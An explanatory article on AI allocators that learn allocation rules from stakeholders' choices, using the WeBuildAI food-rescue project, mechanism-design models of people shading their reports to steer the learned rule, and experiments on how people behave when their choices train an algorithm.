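# Strategic misreporting and performative feedback in AI systems that learn allocation rules from the people they serve

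## How an AI system learns to allocate from the people it serves

An allocator is an AI system that decides who gets how much of a scarce good, such as donated food, transplant organs, money or places in a public service. Its designers can write the rule by hand, or they can use a learned allocation rule, which the system estimates from people's choices or stated preferences. People who agree that need and distance should both count often cannot say how much weight each deserves, but they can usually say which of two recipients they would pick. The drawback is that the people who supply the choices will live under the rule, and many of them have a stake in it. Work on this problem draws on machine learning, social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules perform when people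 respond to them in their own interest.

Grocery stores and other donors call 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, when they have food about to expire. A dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a pantry or a shelter, and volunteers drive the food there. On a busy day one dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the food, mostly because dispatchers chose what was convenient. Sending each donation to the nearest charity would save volunteers time, but donors and the charities near them tend to be in wealthier areas. How much farther volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need is a question of values, and Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year getting an answer from the people involved.

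### From choices to deliveries

The process starts with comparisons made by 23 participants: three staff members, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers (one of the six was a couple). A web application generated two possible recipients at random, and the participant chose which should get the donation. The participant saw the type of donation and, for each recipient, the travel time, the number of clients it served, how recently and how often it had received food, and the income, poverty rate and food access of its neighbourhood. Each participant made 40 to 50 such choices in an hour. The people who eat the food did not take part because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so the staff of the recipient organisations stood in for them.

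The next step turns each person's answers into a utility function, a formula that gives every possible recipient a number for how much that person values sending the food there. This is reward learning from comparisons, and the usual tool for it is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the person's utilities for the two options. If the utilities are equal, the person has a 50% chance of picking either option. The chance of picking the option with higher utility rises to 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

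Suppose a pantry director's utility rises by 0.05 for each percentage point of poverty in the neighbourhood and falls by 0.04 for each minute of driving. Charity A serves an area with 40% poverty and is 30 minutes away, so u(A) = 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. Charity B serves an area with 10% poverty and is 10 minutes away, so u(B) = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Given the gap of 0.7, the model predicts that she picks A about 67% of the time.

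The system learns by reversing this calculation, estimating the gap from her choices. If she picked A in 67 of 100 such pairs, the estimated gap would be the natural logarithm of 67/33, or about 0.7. If she picked A in 90 of them, it would be about 2.2. The more lopsided her choices are, the larger the estimated preference, whatever made them lopsided. In practice nobody answers the same question 100 times, so the fitting procedure looks for the single set of weights that makes all of a person's answers, taken together, most likely.

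Lee and colleagues used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry in which the noise in people's choices follows a normal distribution. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, later fitted Bradley–Terry models to the same project's data, with 19 participants and 45 choices each. Their models correctly predicted 79.5% of the choices held back from the fitting. When tested on 50 new comparisons per person, the original models agreed with between 56% and 94% of a participant's answers. The estimates are therefore usable but fairly rough, and much rougher for some people than for others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences, is built on the same technique, applied to comparisons of a chatbot's possible replies.

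Then the allocator has to combine the utilities. A social welfare function does this: it takes everyone's utility for an option and returns one number for the allocator to maximise. The utilitarian version adds the utilities up. The egalitarian version takes the lowest of them, so that the allocator does as well as it can by whoever fares worst. With the director's numbers from above and invented ones for two other people, the two versions disagree:

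| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Pantry director | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Staff member | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Volunteer | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The sum sends the food to A, and the minimum sends it to B. The second result depends on each person's zero point, which choices cannot reveal because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between utilities. Adding 0.5 to both of the volunteer's numbers would leave her predicted choices unchanged, and the sum would still send the food to A, but the minimum would now send it to A as well. Using the minimum therefore requires a common baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare against what a coin toss between the options would give them.

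The sum has a related weakness, because the scale of each person's estimated weights depends on how consistently they answer. If two people have the same priorities, the one who answers more consistently gets larger estimated weights and so has more influence on the sum.

*WeBuildAI* combined people's rankings instead of adding their utilities. Each person's model ranked the available recipients, and the Borda rule gave no points for last place, one for second to last, and so on up, with the highest total winning. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the project's authors, explains that the project chose this rule because errors in the estimated rankings are unlikely to swap two options whose Borda scores are well separated. However, rankings discard strength of preference. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) bounds the resulting loss, and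 the bound rises as people's choices follow their utilities more closely, since near-certain choices carry little information about strength of preference.

The participants also decided how much each group's rankings should count. On average they gave 46% of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Split evenly within each group, these votes give each staff member about 15 in 100 and each recipient organisation about 3. A person's influence, meaning how much the learned rule changes when only that person changes what they report, therefore depended heavily on their role.

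For each incoming donation, the system uses the learned rule to score recipients and shows the twelve highest-scoring ones to a dispatcher, who decides. Lee and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation using records of 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 means that one organisation receives them all, the rule scored 42 and the human dispatchers 68. The rule also sent food to poorer neighbourhoods than the dispatchers did, with a slightly shorter median trip (5.5 miles against 6.15). Deployment was still only planned when the paper came out. Software that suggests recipients is in use elsewhere. Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms* describes a feature that draws on several factors, including how long a charity has waited since its last donation, but this is different from learning a rule from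 stakeholders' choices.

The last step completes the feedback loop. People who have lived with the deliveries for a while make new choices, and the allocator retrains on those choices. *WeBuildAI* did only part of this. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models, but they did so after writing scoring rules by hand and had no experience of the algorithm's deliveries. The part of the food example that follows deployment is therefore a thought experiment built on a real system.

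### Teaching the rule, claiming under it, being changed by it

Suppose the pantry director's pantry is small. She thinks an organisation's size should hardly matter, but a rule that favoured small organisations would bring her more food, so she picks the smaller one in every close comparison. This is called shading, which means choosing or answering differently from one's real preference in order to move the learned rule in one's favour. She has misrepresented her view of who should get food, though she has not lied about her pantry.

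The standard of protection against shading is strategyproofness. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write f for the rule, t for a person's true preferences, r for any other report that person could make, and s for the reports of everyone else. Then the rule is strategyproof when, for every person and every possible t, r and s,

U(f(t, s)) ≥ U(f(r, s))

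where U is that person's utility, judged by the true preferences t. If the rule involves chance, U is the expected utility. The condition is demanding, because the truth has to be a best report against every combination of other reports, including foolish ones. It is also silent about quality. A rule that always sends food to the nearest charity and ignores all the comparisons is perfectly strategyproof, since no answer changes anything.

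Lee and colleagues considered shading and judged it "virtually impossible" for individuals to benefit, because one person's model feeds into so many unpredictable decisions that the link between an answer and any later delivery is too indirect to exploit. They added that this would need real-world testing. Their reasoning is strong for a person who wants one particular truckload but weaker for the pantry director. She does not need to foresee any single donation, because her pantry will still be small next month and extra weight on smallness helps her on average. The study's data cannot settle the question, since no deliveries depended on the participants' answers at the time they gave them.

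Now suppose the rule is already in force and gives more food to organisations with more clients. The director serves 200 people a month but reports 500. She is misreporting need, which means presenting false or altered facts about oneself, rather than false preferences, to receive more under an existing rule. Some factors are easier to misreport than others. A pantry cannot change the poverty rate of its neighbourhood, and 412 Food Rescue keeps its own record of past donations, but the pantry knows its client numbers best. The rule also determines whether it helps to overstate or understate size, and participants disagreed over whether larger or smaller organisations should come first. Strategyproofness towards preferences does not prevent this kind of misreporting, because a rule can give everyone good reason to answer the comparisons honestly and still reward an inflated client count.

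In the third case, the director answers honestly, but the allocator's deliveries have helped to change her preferences. After a year of regular deliveries, she has bought a cold store and planned her menus around fresh produce. She now cares more about steady supply from nearby donors than she did before, so she answers the next round of comparisons differently. The allocator then retrains on data that its own deliveries helped to produce. This is performative feedback, and it raises the question of what the retrained rule is tracking. It differs from the routine change in ranking that occurs when a charity receives food. That charity will rank lower the next week because "weeks since last donation" is one of the factors, without any change in the rule or in anyone's preferences.

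*WeBuildAI* offers some evidence that sincere answers change easily. One staff member focused on travel time when she answered comparisons, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, but gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote a scoring rule. Another participant, a volunteer, had favoured larger organisations in some cases and smaller ones in others, but when she wrote her rule she decided that size should not matter. The format of the exercise caused these shifts, so they don't show how a year of deliveries would change people's answers. But since sincere answers can shift this way, a changed answer is weak evidence of shading.

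### Why several people are different from one

Much of the research on machines that learn what people want assumes a single person. Its standard model is the assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which only the person knows her utility function, but she and the machine receive the same payoff. If the director were the only person the allocator served, she would gain nothing by exaggerating her concern for poverty. The allocator would send food on longer trips than she thinks worthwhile, so it would be in her interest to teach it well.

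That changes when the other 22 participants are added, because the allocator then serves the whole group while she still judges the outcome by her own values. If the others give poverty less weight than she does, her honest answers will lead to a rule that gives it less weight than she wants, and exaggerating may bring the rule closer to her preference.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) formalises this situation as a multi-principal assistance game, in which one machine acts for N people, each with a private utility function that the machine does not know. The machine tries to maximise a social welfare function of all N utilities, while each person tries to maximise their own. A person's payoff can have two parts, what they get from the choices they make while teaching and what they get from the machine's later actions. In the food example, the teaching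 choices concern imaginary charities, so the first part is close to zero and people lose nothing directly by answering falsely.

A second paper from 2020, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues), points out that existing learning methods assume people's behaviour reflects their true preferences, but people in the game no longer have a reason to reveal those preferences truthfully.

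How much this matters depends on how much people disagree, and about what. In the food data, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that participants mostly shared the direction of their preferences but differed in their strength. Nearly everyone wanted poorer areas to get more and long drives to count against a match. A participant who wanted to misreport would therefore seldom need to invent a preference. Exaggerating a real one would usually be enough, and exaggeration is harder to detect.

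## When it pays to shade a choice

Whether the pantry director gains by exaggerating depends on five things:

- her influence on the learned rule
- how far the outcome she expects lies from the one she wants
- her stake in the allocations the rule will make
- what it costs her to choose against her real preference
- how much she knows about the way the rule learns.

A person cannot gain by shading her choice if she has no influence, no disagreement or no stake. A rule that sets a single number is simple enough to show how the five factors combine.

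### Five people and one budget

An allocator asks five people what share of a budget one service should get and sets the share at the mean of their answers. The five want 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each person's figure is their peak, and they are worse off the farther the actual share lies from it. (Real allocators usually estimate such figures from comparisons, but the incentive is easier to see when people state the number outright.)

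If everyone tells the truth, the share is 0.70, which is too high for the person who wants 0.5. Her answer counts for a fifth of the mean, so she would have to report −0.5 to bring the share down to 0.5 by herself. The lowest possible answer is 0, which brings the share to 0.60.

The other four can do the same arithmetic. If shading costs nothing, they end up with reports of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the share is 0.60. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which nobody can gain by changing only their own:

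- The person who wants 0.5 finds the share too high, but she already reports 0, and any other report would raise it.
- The person who wants 0.6 has exactly what she wants.
- The people who want 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 find the share too low, but they already report 1, and any other report would lower it.

It is also the only equilibrium. In any equilibrium, everyone who wants more than the current share reports 1 and everyone who wants less reports 0, and only a share of 0.60 is consistent with those reports.

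Compared with the truthful result, two people are better off by 0.1 and three are worse off by 0.1. The low side wins because it has more room to exaggerate. Its two members can take 1.1 off the total by reporting 0, whereas the three on the high side can add only 0.6 by reporting 1.

Shading damages the data more than it damages the share. Any five people would give the same reports if two wanted 0.60 or less and three wanted 0.60 or more. Anyone who took the reports at face value would conclude that two people want nothing spent on the service and three want the whole budget spent on it, when all five want at least half. Switching to the median afterwards would not help, since the median of the shaded reports is 1. If the allocator had announced the median in advance, the share would have been 0.70, because a person who misreports can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from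 what they want.

### Adding a cost

Choosing against one's preference usually has a downside. If the choices people make while teaching the system have real consequences, a false choice immediately brings them a worse result. If the choices have no real consequences, people may still feel uncomfortable lying or risk being found out.

Suppose this cost grows with the square of the shading, so that a slight exaggeration is almost free and a gross one is expensive. Let p be a person's peak, x0 the share that would result if she answered truthfully, n the number of people, and s the amount she adds to her true answer. Her shading moves the mean by s/n. Let B measure her stake and c her cost of shading. Her total loss is then

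L(s) = B(x0 + s/n − p)² + cs²

The best s is where the slope of this curve is zero:

(2B/n)(x0 + s/n − p) + 2cs = 0

Multiplying by n²/2 and collecting the terms in s gives

s = (p − x0) · Bn / (cn² + B)

She shades her choice in the direction of her disagreement, by an amount proportional to it. Stake and cost affect that amount only through their ratio, B/c, so doubling both changes nothing.

With B/c = 5, the person who wants a share of 0.5 when the truthful share is 0.7 shades her report by −0.167 if she is one of five people. She reports 0.333, and the share falls to 0.667. If she is one of 500, she shades by only −0.002.

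As the group grows, her gain from shading shrinks even faster than the shading itself. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) defines regret as the most that one person can gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Here her regret is B/(cn² + B) times the loss she would suffer by telling the truth, or about 17% of that loss with five people and 0.002% with 500. A quadratic cost never removes shading completely, because the cost of a very small misreport is less than the gain from it. But if she also faces a fixed cost, such as the effort of working out the best answer, she will tell the truth whenever the gain is smaller than that cost.

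The formula takes the other people's answers as given. If everyone shades at once and nobody reaches the limits of 0 and 1, each person shades by B(p − x)/(cn), where x is the final share. When all of them have the same B/c, the exaggerations cancel and the share stays at the truthful mean, although the data now overstate the disagreement. With n = 5 and B/c = 5, everyone appears to be twice as far from the mean as they really are. (In the example, the person who wants 0.9 would need to report 1.1. She has to stop at 1, so the share slips to about 0.69.)

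When people differ in B/c, the final share becomes a mean of their true peaks, weighted in proportion to 1 + B/(cn). Honest people therefore lose influence to those with more at stake or fewer scruples about misreporting. In a group of five, someone whose B/c is 5 counts twice as much as someone who never shades.

### Stake, disagreement and knowledge

When an allocator learns its rule from people's choices, the later allocations can matter far more to a person than the choices that teach it. In the multi-principal assistance game, Fickinger and colleagues put a weight of α on a person's payoff during teaching and 1 − α on their payoff from the machine's later actions. α rises with the number of demonstrations and falls with the number of times the machine acts. If an hour of comparisons sets the rule for years of deliveries, α is close to zero. Retraining adds later rounds to the calculation.

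For small enough α, a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 applies. If the machine's method involves no chance, its designer can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do) for every possible set of preferences only if the method allows just two possible outcomes or one person decides everything. The theorem doesn't imply that a given person in a given group has something to gain by shading a choice.

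In their simulation, whether a person gains by misleading the machine depends on what the other person values. Two people each demonstrate a route through a small grid, and the machine infers a single set of values from both routes. The second person gives the grid's three features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. Her best demonstration is honest when the other person values only the first feature, which she also likes. If the other person values only the third feature, to which she is indifferent, the solver finds that a misleading route serves her better. That route aims for twice her ideal mix of features minus the other person's, so that the average of the two matches her ideal. This is also the best report when two people set a mean and misreporting carries no penalty.

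With quadratic losses, a person who is unsure of the outcome can still use the formula by replacing x0 with her average forecast. The pantry director needs to forecast only how much weight the rule will give to smallness, not individual deliveries. But if she has no idea whether the rule will land above or below her peak, her expected disagreement is zero and she has no reason to shade in either direction.

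Uncertainty about how the rule learns protects it better. Suppose she doesn't know her influence, and call it a, so that a report shaded by s moves the share by a·s. If her uncertainty about a is independent of her uncertainty about the outcome, her best shading is

s = (p − x0) · B·E[a] / (c + B·E[a²])

where E stands for the average over what she believes possible. In the five-person case, suppose she thinks there is a one in four chance that her answers push the share in the wrong direction. The average influence E[a] halves, from 0.2 to 0.1, while E[a²] stays the same, so she shades half as much. At even odds she does not shade at all. An allocator that learns from comparisons over many factors gives people more reason for such doubt than a mean does, but an obvious factor such as size leaves little room for it.

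### From one person to a bloc

Now suppose that m of the n people have the same peak and agree to shade by the same amount s. Together they move the mean by ms/n, so each member's loss is

L(s) = B(x0 + ms/n − p)² + cs²

and setting the slope to zero as before gives

s = (p − x0) · Bmn / (cn² + Bm²)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by n² leaves only the ratio m/n, so the result depends on the bloc's share of the crowd, not the crowd's size. A bloc of 100 among 500 people behaves exactly like one person among five. The table still uses p = 0.5, x0 = 0.7 and B/c = 5, and its last column gives the reduction in each member's loss compared with everyone telling the truth.

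| People | Acting together | Shading by each | Resulting share | Cut in each member's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −0.167 | 0.667 | 17% |
| 500 | 1 | −0.002 | 0.700 | 0.002% |
| 500 | 10 | −0.020 | 0.700 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 100 | −0.167 | 0.667 | 17% |
| 500 | 250 | −0.222 | 0.589 | 56% |

When votes are unequal, the bloc's share of the votes replaces m/n. With the same disagreement and the same B/c, one recipient organisation in the food project, with about 3% of the votes, would shade by 0.03. If all eight acted together, with 24% of the votes, each would shade by 0.19. The project combined rankings instead of taking a mean, so these figures are only a rough guide to what its participants could have done.

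A bloc like this is hard to sustain. If one of the 100 members answers honestly, the share moves by only 0.0003, and she avoids everything she would lose by shading. Every other member can reason the same way. The bloc figures therefore apply to groups whose members can check on each other, or to a single actor who controls many reports, for example through fake accounts. They overstate what 100 like-minded strangers would do.

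In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study what happens when blocs do stay united. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers later proposed learning a list of weights for each participant, called a preference vector, and averaging the vectors. Feffer and colleagues model a population split into a majority and a minority, each in complete internal agreement. Each group reports a vector of length 1, and only the direction of the average matters.

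Suppose the minority is 30% of the population. Its report contributes an arrow of length 0.3 to the average, and the majority's contributes one of length 0.7. Because the majority's arrow is longer, the majority can make the average point in any direction, whatever the minority reports. Its best reply is to make the average point exactly along its own true vector. The majority therefore wins every disputed case in any equilibrium where each group settles on one report. Such an equilibrium does not always exist, because the minority may still be able to pull the average towards itself and set off another round of adjustment.

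Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller fraction of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two groups' values move apart. Feffer and colleagues assumed that each group agrees perfectly to simplify the analysis, and their model includes no penalty for misreporting, so the 100% figure is an extreme case. How well a real majority could misreport strategically depends on whether it could organise.

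### Do large numbers make the problem vanish?

A common reply is that one person in a large crowd has too little influence for shading to be worthwhile. The Wharton School makes this argument to its MBA students, whom it assigns to courses based on their stated preferences. Its training slides say that nobody can move the prices the system uses, because each student is "only one of 1600 students".

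*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) turns this reply into a precise criterion. A rule is strategyproof in the large if, for any tolerance ε > 0, there is a crowd size beyond which nobody can expect to gain more than ε by misreporting. This is weaker than full strategyproofness because truthful reporting only has to be approximately best, only in large crowds, and only on average over what the others might report rather than against every particular set of reports.

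Azevedo and Budish split the gain from a misreport into two parts: what a person gets by being treated as someone who gave a different report, with the overall pattern of reports held fixed, and what she gets by shifting that pattern. Only the second part shrinks as the number of people, n, grows. If nobody ever prefers what another person receives, the first part cannot be positive. Azevedo and Budish prove that the largest expected gain under such envy-free rules shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n.

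Having many participants discourages misreporting under some rules but not others. In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay what they bid, so a bidder wants to bid less than the goods are worth to her however many rivals she has. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same price, and one bidder among many can hardly change it. Azevedo and Budish cite evidence of considerable bid shading in pay-as-bid auctions of government securities and negligible shading in uniform-price ones, even with as few as 13 bidders. An allocator that used a person's answers both to train the common rule and to set her own portion could have the same problem as a pay-as-bid auction, and adding more people would not solve it.

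Most of the allocators considered so far have only the second part, since everyone lives under the same learned rule. The published version of the paper (2019) explains why this is not reassuring. When all participants get the same outcome, as in voting, nobody can envy anyone, so every rule that treats participants alike passes the test, but only because no single report matters in the limit. Azevedo and Budish conclude that their criterion is not useful for voting. They propose a stricter version, which voting rules fail because it also requires the truth to be strictly better than at least one other report.

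The slogan about 1600 students therefore gives Wharton students a stronger reason to tell the truth than it gives pantry directors. A Wharton student who lies about her preferences can end up with a bad timetable, whereas a pantry director who is one of 1600 has almost nothing to gain or lose by shading her choices.

Suppose each of the five people in the budget example is replaced by 100 who want the same thing, and shading again carries no penalty. The equilibrium has the same form, with 200 reports of 0, 300 reports of 1 and a share of 0.60. If one of the people who want 0.5 reported truthfully, the share would rise by 0.001. Each person gains very little from shading, yet the share is 0.10 away from the truthful result and the data are as useless as they were with five people.

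Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025) object in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* that large-market guarantees limit each person's incentive to misreport separately, then assume that people will settle for an approximately best report. These guarantees do not ensure that truth is exactly the best report for any fraction of participants, and outcomes may differ a lot from the prediction even if only a small fraction misreports. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) describes a rule that people can still manipulate even though it meets the large-market standard, with gains from misreporting of at most 1/n. Nguyen and colleagues therefore require that, in a large enough market, truth be the best report for everyone at once with probability close to 1. Their definition still considers one person's misreport at a time, so it offers no direct protection against a group that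 misreports together.

When shading has a cost, a large crowd can keep it small, but the crowd has to be large compared with the ratio of stake to cost, B/c. For large n, the amount of shading is close to (p − x0)(B/c)/n. At B/c = 5, a crowd of 500 is large enough. At B/c = 5,000, which is conceivable when the comparisons concern imaginary charities and the deliveries are real, the same person in that crowd would shade their choice all the way to 0.

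The guarantee also depends on what people know about each other, because it assumes that other people's reports are independent draws from a distribution in which every possible report has some chance of appearing. Azevedo and Budish show how it can fail without this assumption, using a uniform-price auction with two units for sale per bidder. If a bidder knows that everyone else will bid $100 a unit for two units, she can ask for one instead of two and bring the price down from $100 to zero, however many bidders there are. Such exact knowledge is rare, and they show that the guarantee still holds under ordinary uncertainty about how people overall will report. But an allocator that turns its learned weights into a yes-or-no decision can have similar tipping points. *Divide and Confer* (2025) studies a yes-or-no decision that draws on information spread across a large population. In its limiting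 condition, each person still has a small effect on the distribution of reports, so the incentive constraint remains however large the population becomes.

The reply from large numbers is strongest for a large, unorganised crowd whose members find lying at least mildly unpleasant. The relevant crowd is the people who teach the rule, who may be far fewer than the people it affects. In the food project, only 23 people taught the rule. With equal votes, a disagreement of 0.2 and B/c = 5, one of them acting alone would shade by 0.04 and cut her loss by about 1%. If five of them acted together, each would shade by about 0.18 and cut their loss by 19%.

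## What people do when their choices train an allocator

The shading formula applies whether a person's peak is the rule that pays her most or the rule she thinks is fair. If people care only about money, they should steer the rule towards their own gain, try harder when more of their money depends on it, and stop when their data have little effect. Since 2020, two research groups have tested these predictions by having people train an algorithm while playing simple money-splitting games. Where participants changed their behaviour, they mostly moved towards fairness, even when it cost them money, and the size of the change did not vary with how much they had at stake.

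### Turning down money to teach fairness

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. Both collect their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if she refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether responders become stricter when they believe a machine is learning from them. They recruited 217 people through the online panel Prolific and analysed the choices of 213. Each person accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers told 110 people that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Each responder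 received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly drawn round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or a little over half a cent on average.

People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did (p = 0.01). If training made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about one in a hundred such experiments. The gap, estimated from the test statistic, was about 0.36 standard deviations, roughly a third of the typical spread between participants. The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. Participants also treated offers from the AI and from people alike, so a dislike of machines does not explain the result.

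Self-interest could explain the extra rejections, because an AI that learns that people turn down low offers may make higher ones, and the bonus rate in the later session would be 15% instead of 5%. A second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other participants would face. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. They also rejected more offers of $4, which had not happened in the first experiment.

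The two training groups did not differ detectably from each other, and the figures rule out a difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. If expecting to face the AI oneself had any additional effect, it was at most about half the effect of knowing that an AI was learning.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair even when they get nothing out of it. They also raise the possibility that people train the AI well for strangers because they expect strangers to do the same for them. Some of the gap between the training groups and the control group may also come from a feeling of being watched, since the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group did not.

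The researchers also did not tell participants how the AI would learn. It could copy a responder's sense of fairness or look for the lowest offer she would accept, and it would use the same answers very differently in each case. Participants could only guess which answers would serve them best, so the experiment is a weak test of strategic skill.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift in five experiments, whether or not participants could benefit from the training. They then invited participants back to play and told them that nobody would use their answers for training this time. Those who had trained an AI before kept behaving as they had during training.

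Continuing to reject low offers after the training ends is hard to explain as misreporting for gain, because someone who rejects them only to change the rule has no reason to keep losing money once they can no longer influence it. Treiman and colleagues think the behaviour had become a habit, though a wish to act consistently would have the same effect. Either way, asking people again after the training has ended does not reliably show how they would have behaved without it.

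### The chance of ending up on the losing side

In the dictator game, the receiver has to take whatever the other player, the dictator, gives her. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) used this game in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* to study a real algorithm that learned from people and allocated money. The participants were students in Frankfurt who took part online in 2020, including 161 dictators, each paired with a receiver.

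Both members of a pair first did the same five dull tasks, so that each had an equal claim to the money. One of them, the dictator, then made 30 choices between two ways of splitting it. The selfish option never gave her less than the other. A random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, learned from her 30 choices and chose the split in a 31st game. The pair was paid for one of the dictator's choices, drawn at random, and for the algorithm's choice. The algorithm's one decision therefore mattered as much to their earnings as all 30 of hers combined. Participants earned €13.17 on average for about 45 minutes.

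All the dictators knew they were training an algorithm. The five groups differed in whom the algorithm would decide for and what the dictator stood to gain or lose. The table covers the games in which the selfish option was better for the dictator and worse for the receiver.

| What the algorithm's decisions affected | Dictators | Selfish choices | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own pair | 34 | 66% | 4.6 |
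| Her own pair and a later pair | 34 | 68% | 4.2 |
| The same, and she also gets half of what the later dictator gets from the algorithm | 30 | 73% | 3.3 |
| The same, but with a 50% chance that she gets half of the later receiver's amount instead | 31 | 48% | 3.0 |
| Her own pair, with a 50% chance that she and her receiver swap the amounts the algorithm gives them | 32 | 58% | 3.5 |

When dictators learned that their choices would also affect strangers in a later session, their behaviour did not change detectably. This is only weak evidence of no effect, because with 34 dictators in each group the data are compatible with anything from a 10-percentage-point fall in selfish choices to a 15-point rise. When dictators also had a share in the later dictator's earnings, selfish choices rose to 73%. Self-interest predicts a rise, but one of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

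The risk of receiving the later receiver's amount had a much larger effect, reducing selfish choices from 73% to 48%. The standard errors imply a true difference of roughly 16 to 33 percentage points. The result remained statistically significant after every correction Klockmann and colleagues made for multiple comparisons.

A dictator who may end up with the receiver's money has a weak selfish reason to teach the algorithm generosity. Only 10% of her expected earnings came from a receiver's amount in the group with the large effect, compared with 25% in the group where she might swap amounts with her own receiver. Self-interest therefore predicts a bigger shift in the second group. Those dictators made selfish choices 58% of the time, which is not clearly different from the 66% among dictators who faced no swap (p = 0.18). There is no sign that a larger stake has a larger effect. It would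 also be rash to conclude the reverse, because the 10-point gap between the two groups that faced a swap mostly disappears after correction.

Klockmann and colleagues interpret the result as showing that people feel responsible towards a later generation only if they could be harmed themselves. A simpler explanation is that people imagine the receiver's position when they might swap roles. Some earlier experiments, which involved no algorithm, found that people choose less selfishly when they do not know which role they will have.

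The Frankfurt result does not necessarily contradict the ultimatum experiments, in which people changed their behaviour for the sake of strangers, because the two studies compared different things. In the ultimatum experiments, the control group did not know about any training. In Frankfurt, every group knew about it, and the groups differed in who else the training would affect. Knowing that a machine is learning may be enough to change people's choices, while hearing about one more group of beneficiaries adds little.

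### When each person's data count for less

The previous section's argument from large numbers implies that people stop shading when their influence becomes tiny. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) varied influence directly. They used the same games and reused the 34 dictators from the first row of the table as the baseline. These dictators supplied all the data for the algorithm that decided for their own pair, and they chose selfishly 66% of the time when interests conflicted.

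For 29 other dictators, the researchers pooled each person's choices with those of 99 earlier participants, so each dictator supplied 1% of the training data. These dictators chose selfishly 80% of the time, 14 percentage points more than the baseline (p = 0.019). Another 34 dictators each supplied half the training data, with one earlier dictator supplying the other half, and the resulting algorithm affected both pairs' earnings. They also chose selfishly 80% of the time (p = 0.010).

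Purely selfish dictators would always choose the selfish option in all of these groups, so money alone cannot explain the difference. Klockmann and colleagues attribute it to how responsible people feel. When others also contribute data, people can tell themselves that the outcome is not really their doing. This resembles the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others could.

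But pooling the data also weakens the link between a dictator's choices and her own later earnings. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had 30 dictators train an algorithm that decided only for another pair, while someone else's choices trained the algorithm that decided for them. These dictators were fully responsible for the training but had no financial interest in it. They made selfish choices 69% of the time, close to the baseline, which suggests that responsibility matters more than money.

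The evidence for this last step is weak. The gap between the 69% and the 66% is small, but its margin of error runs from about −10 to +15 points, which includes the 14-point financial effect it is supposed to rule out. The effect of pooling itself looks better supported. Both comparisons above use the same 34 baseline dictators, so an unusual baseline group could have produced both results. But if the baseline is instead the group that trained for another pair, the gaps are still about 12 points, a little more than twice their standard errors.

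The shading formula fits part of this pattern if the peak is a fairness ideal. People with full influence would shift their choices towards the ideal, and people with 1% influence would choose as they normally do. But under the formula, someone who supplies half the data should make at least half of the full shift, as long as the other person's data look like her own ordinary choices. In the experiment, dictators who supplied half the data behaved just like those who supplied 1%. Sharing responsibility with even one other person seems to have removed its effect.

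Dictators also did not compensate for what they expected others to teach the algorithm. Klockmann and colleagues asked dictators whose earnings depended partly on other people's choices to predict what the algorithm would choose for them in three test games. Someone who wants a fair algorithm and expects her partner's data to be selfish should make more generous choices to offset it. Among dictators who shared the training with one other person, however, each additional selfish prediction was associated with 7.6 points more selfish choices. This does not prove that expectations drive behaviour, since people may assume that others are like themselves, but it gives no support to the idea that people try to offset the selfishness they expect from others.

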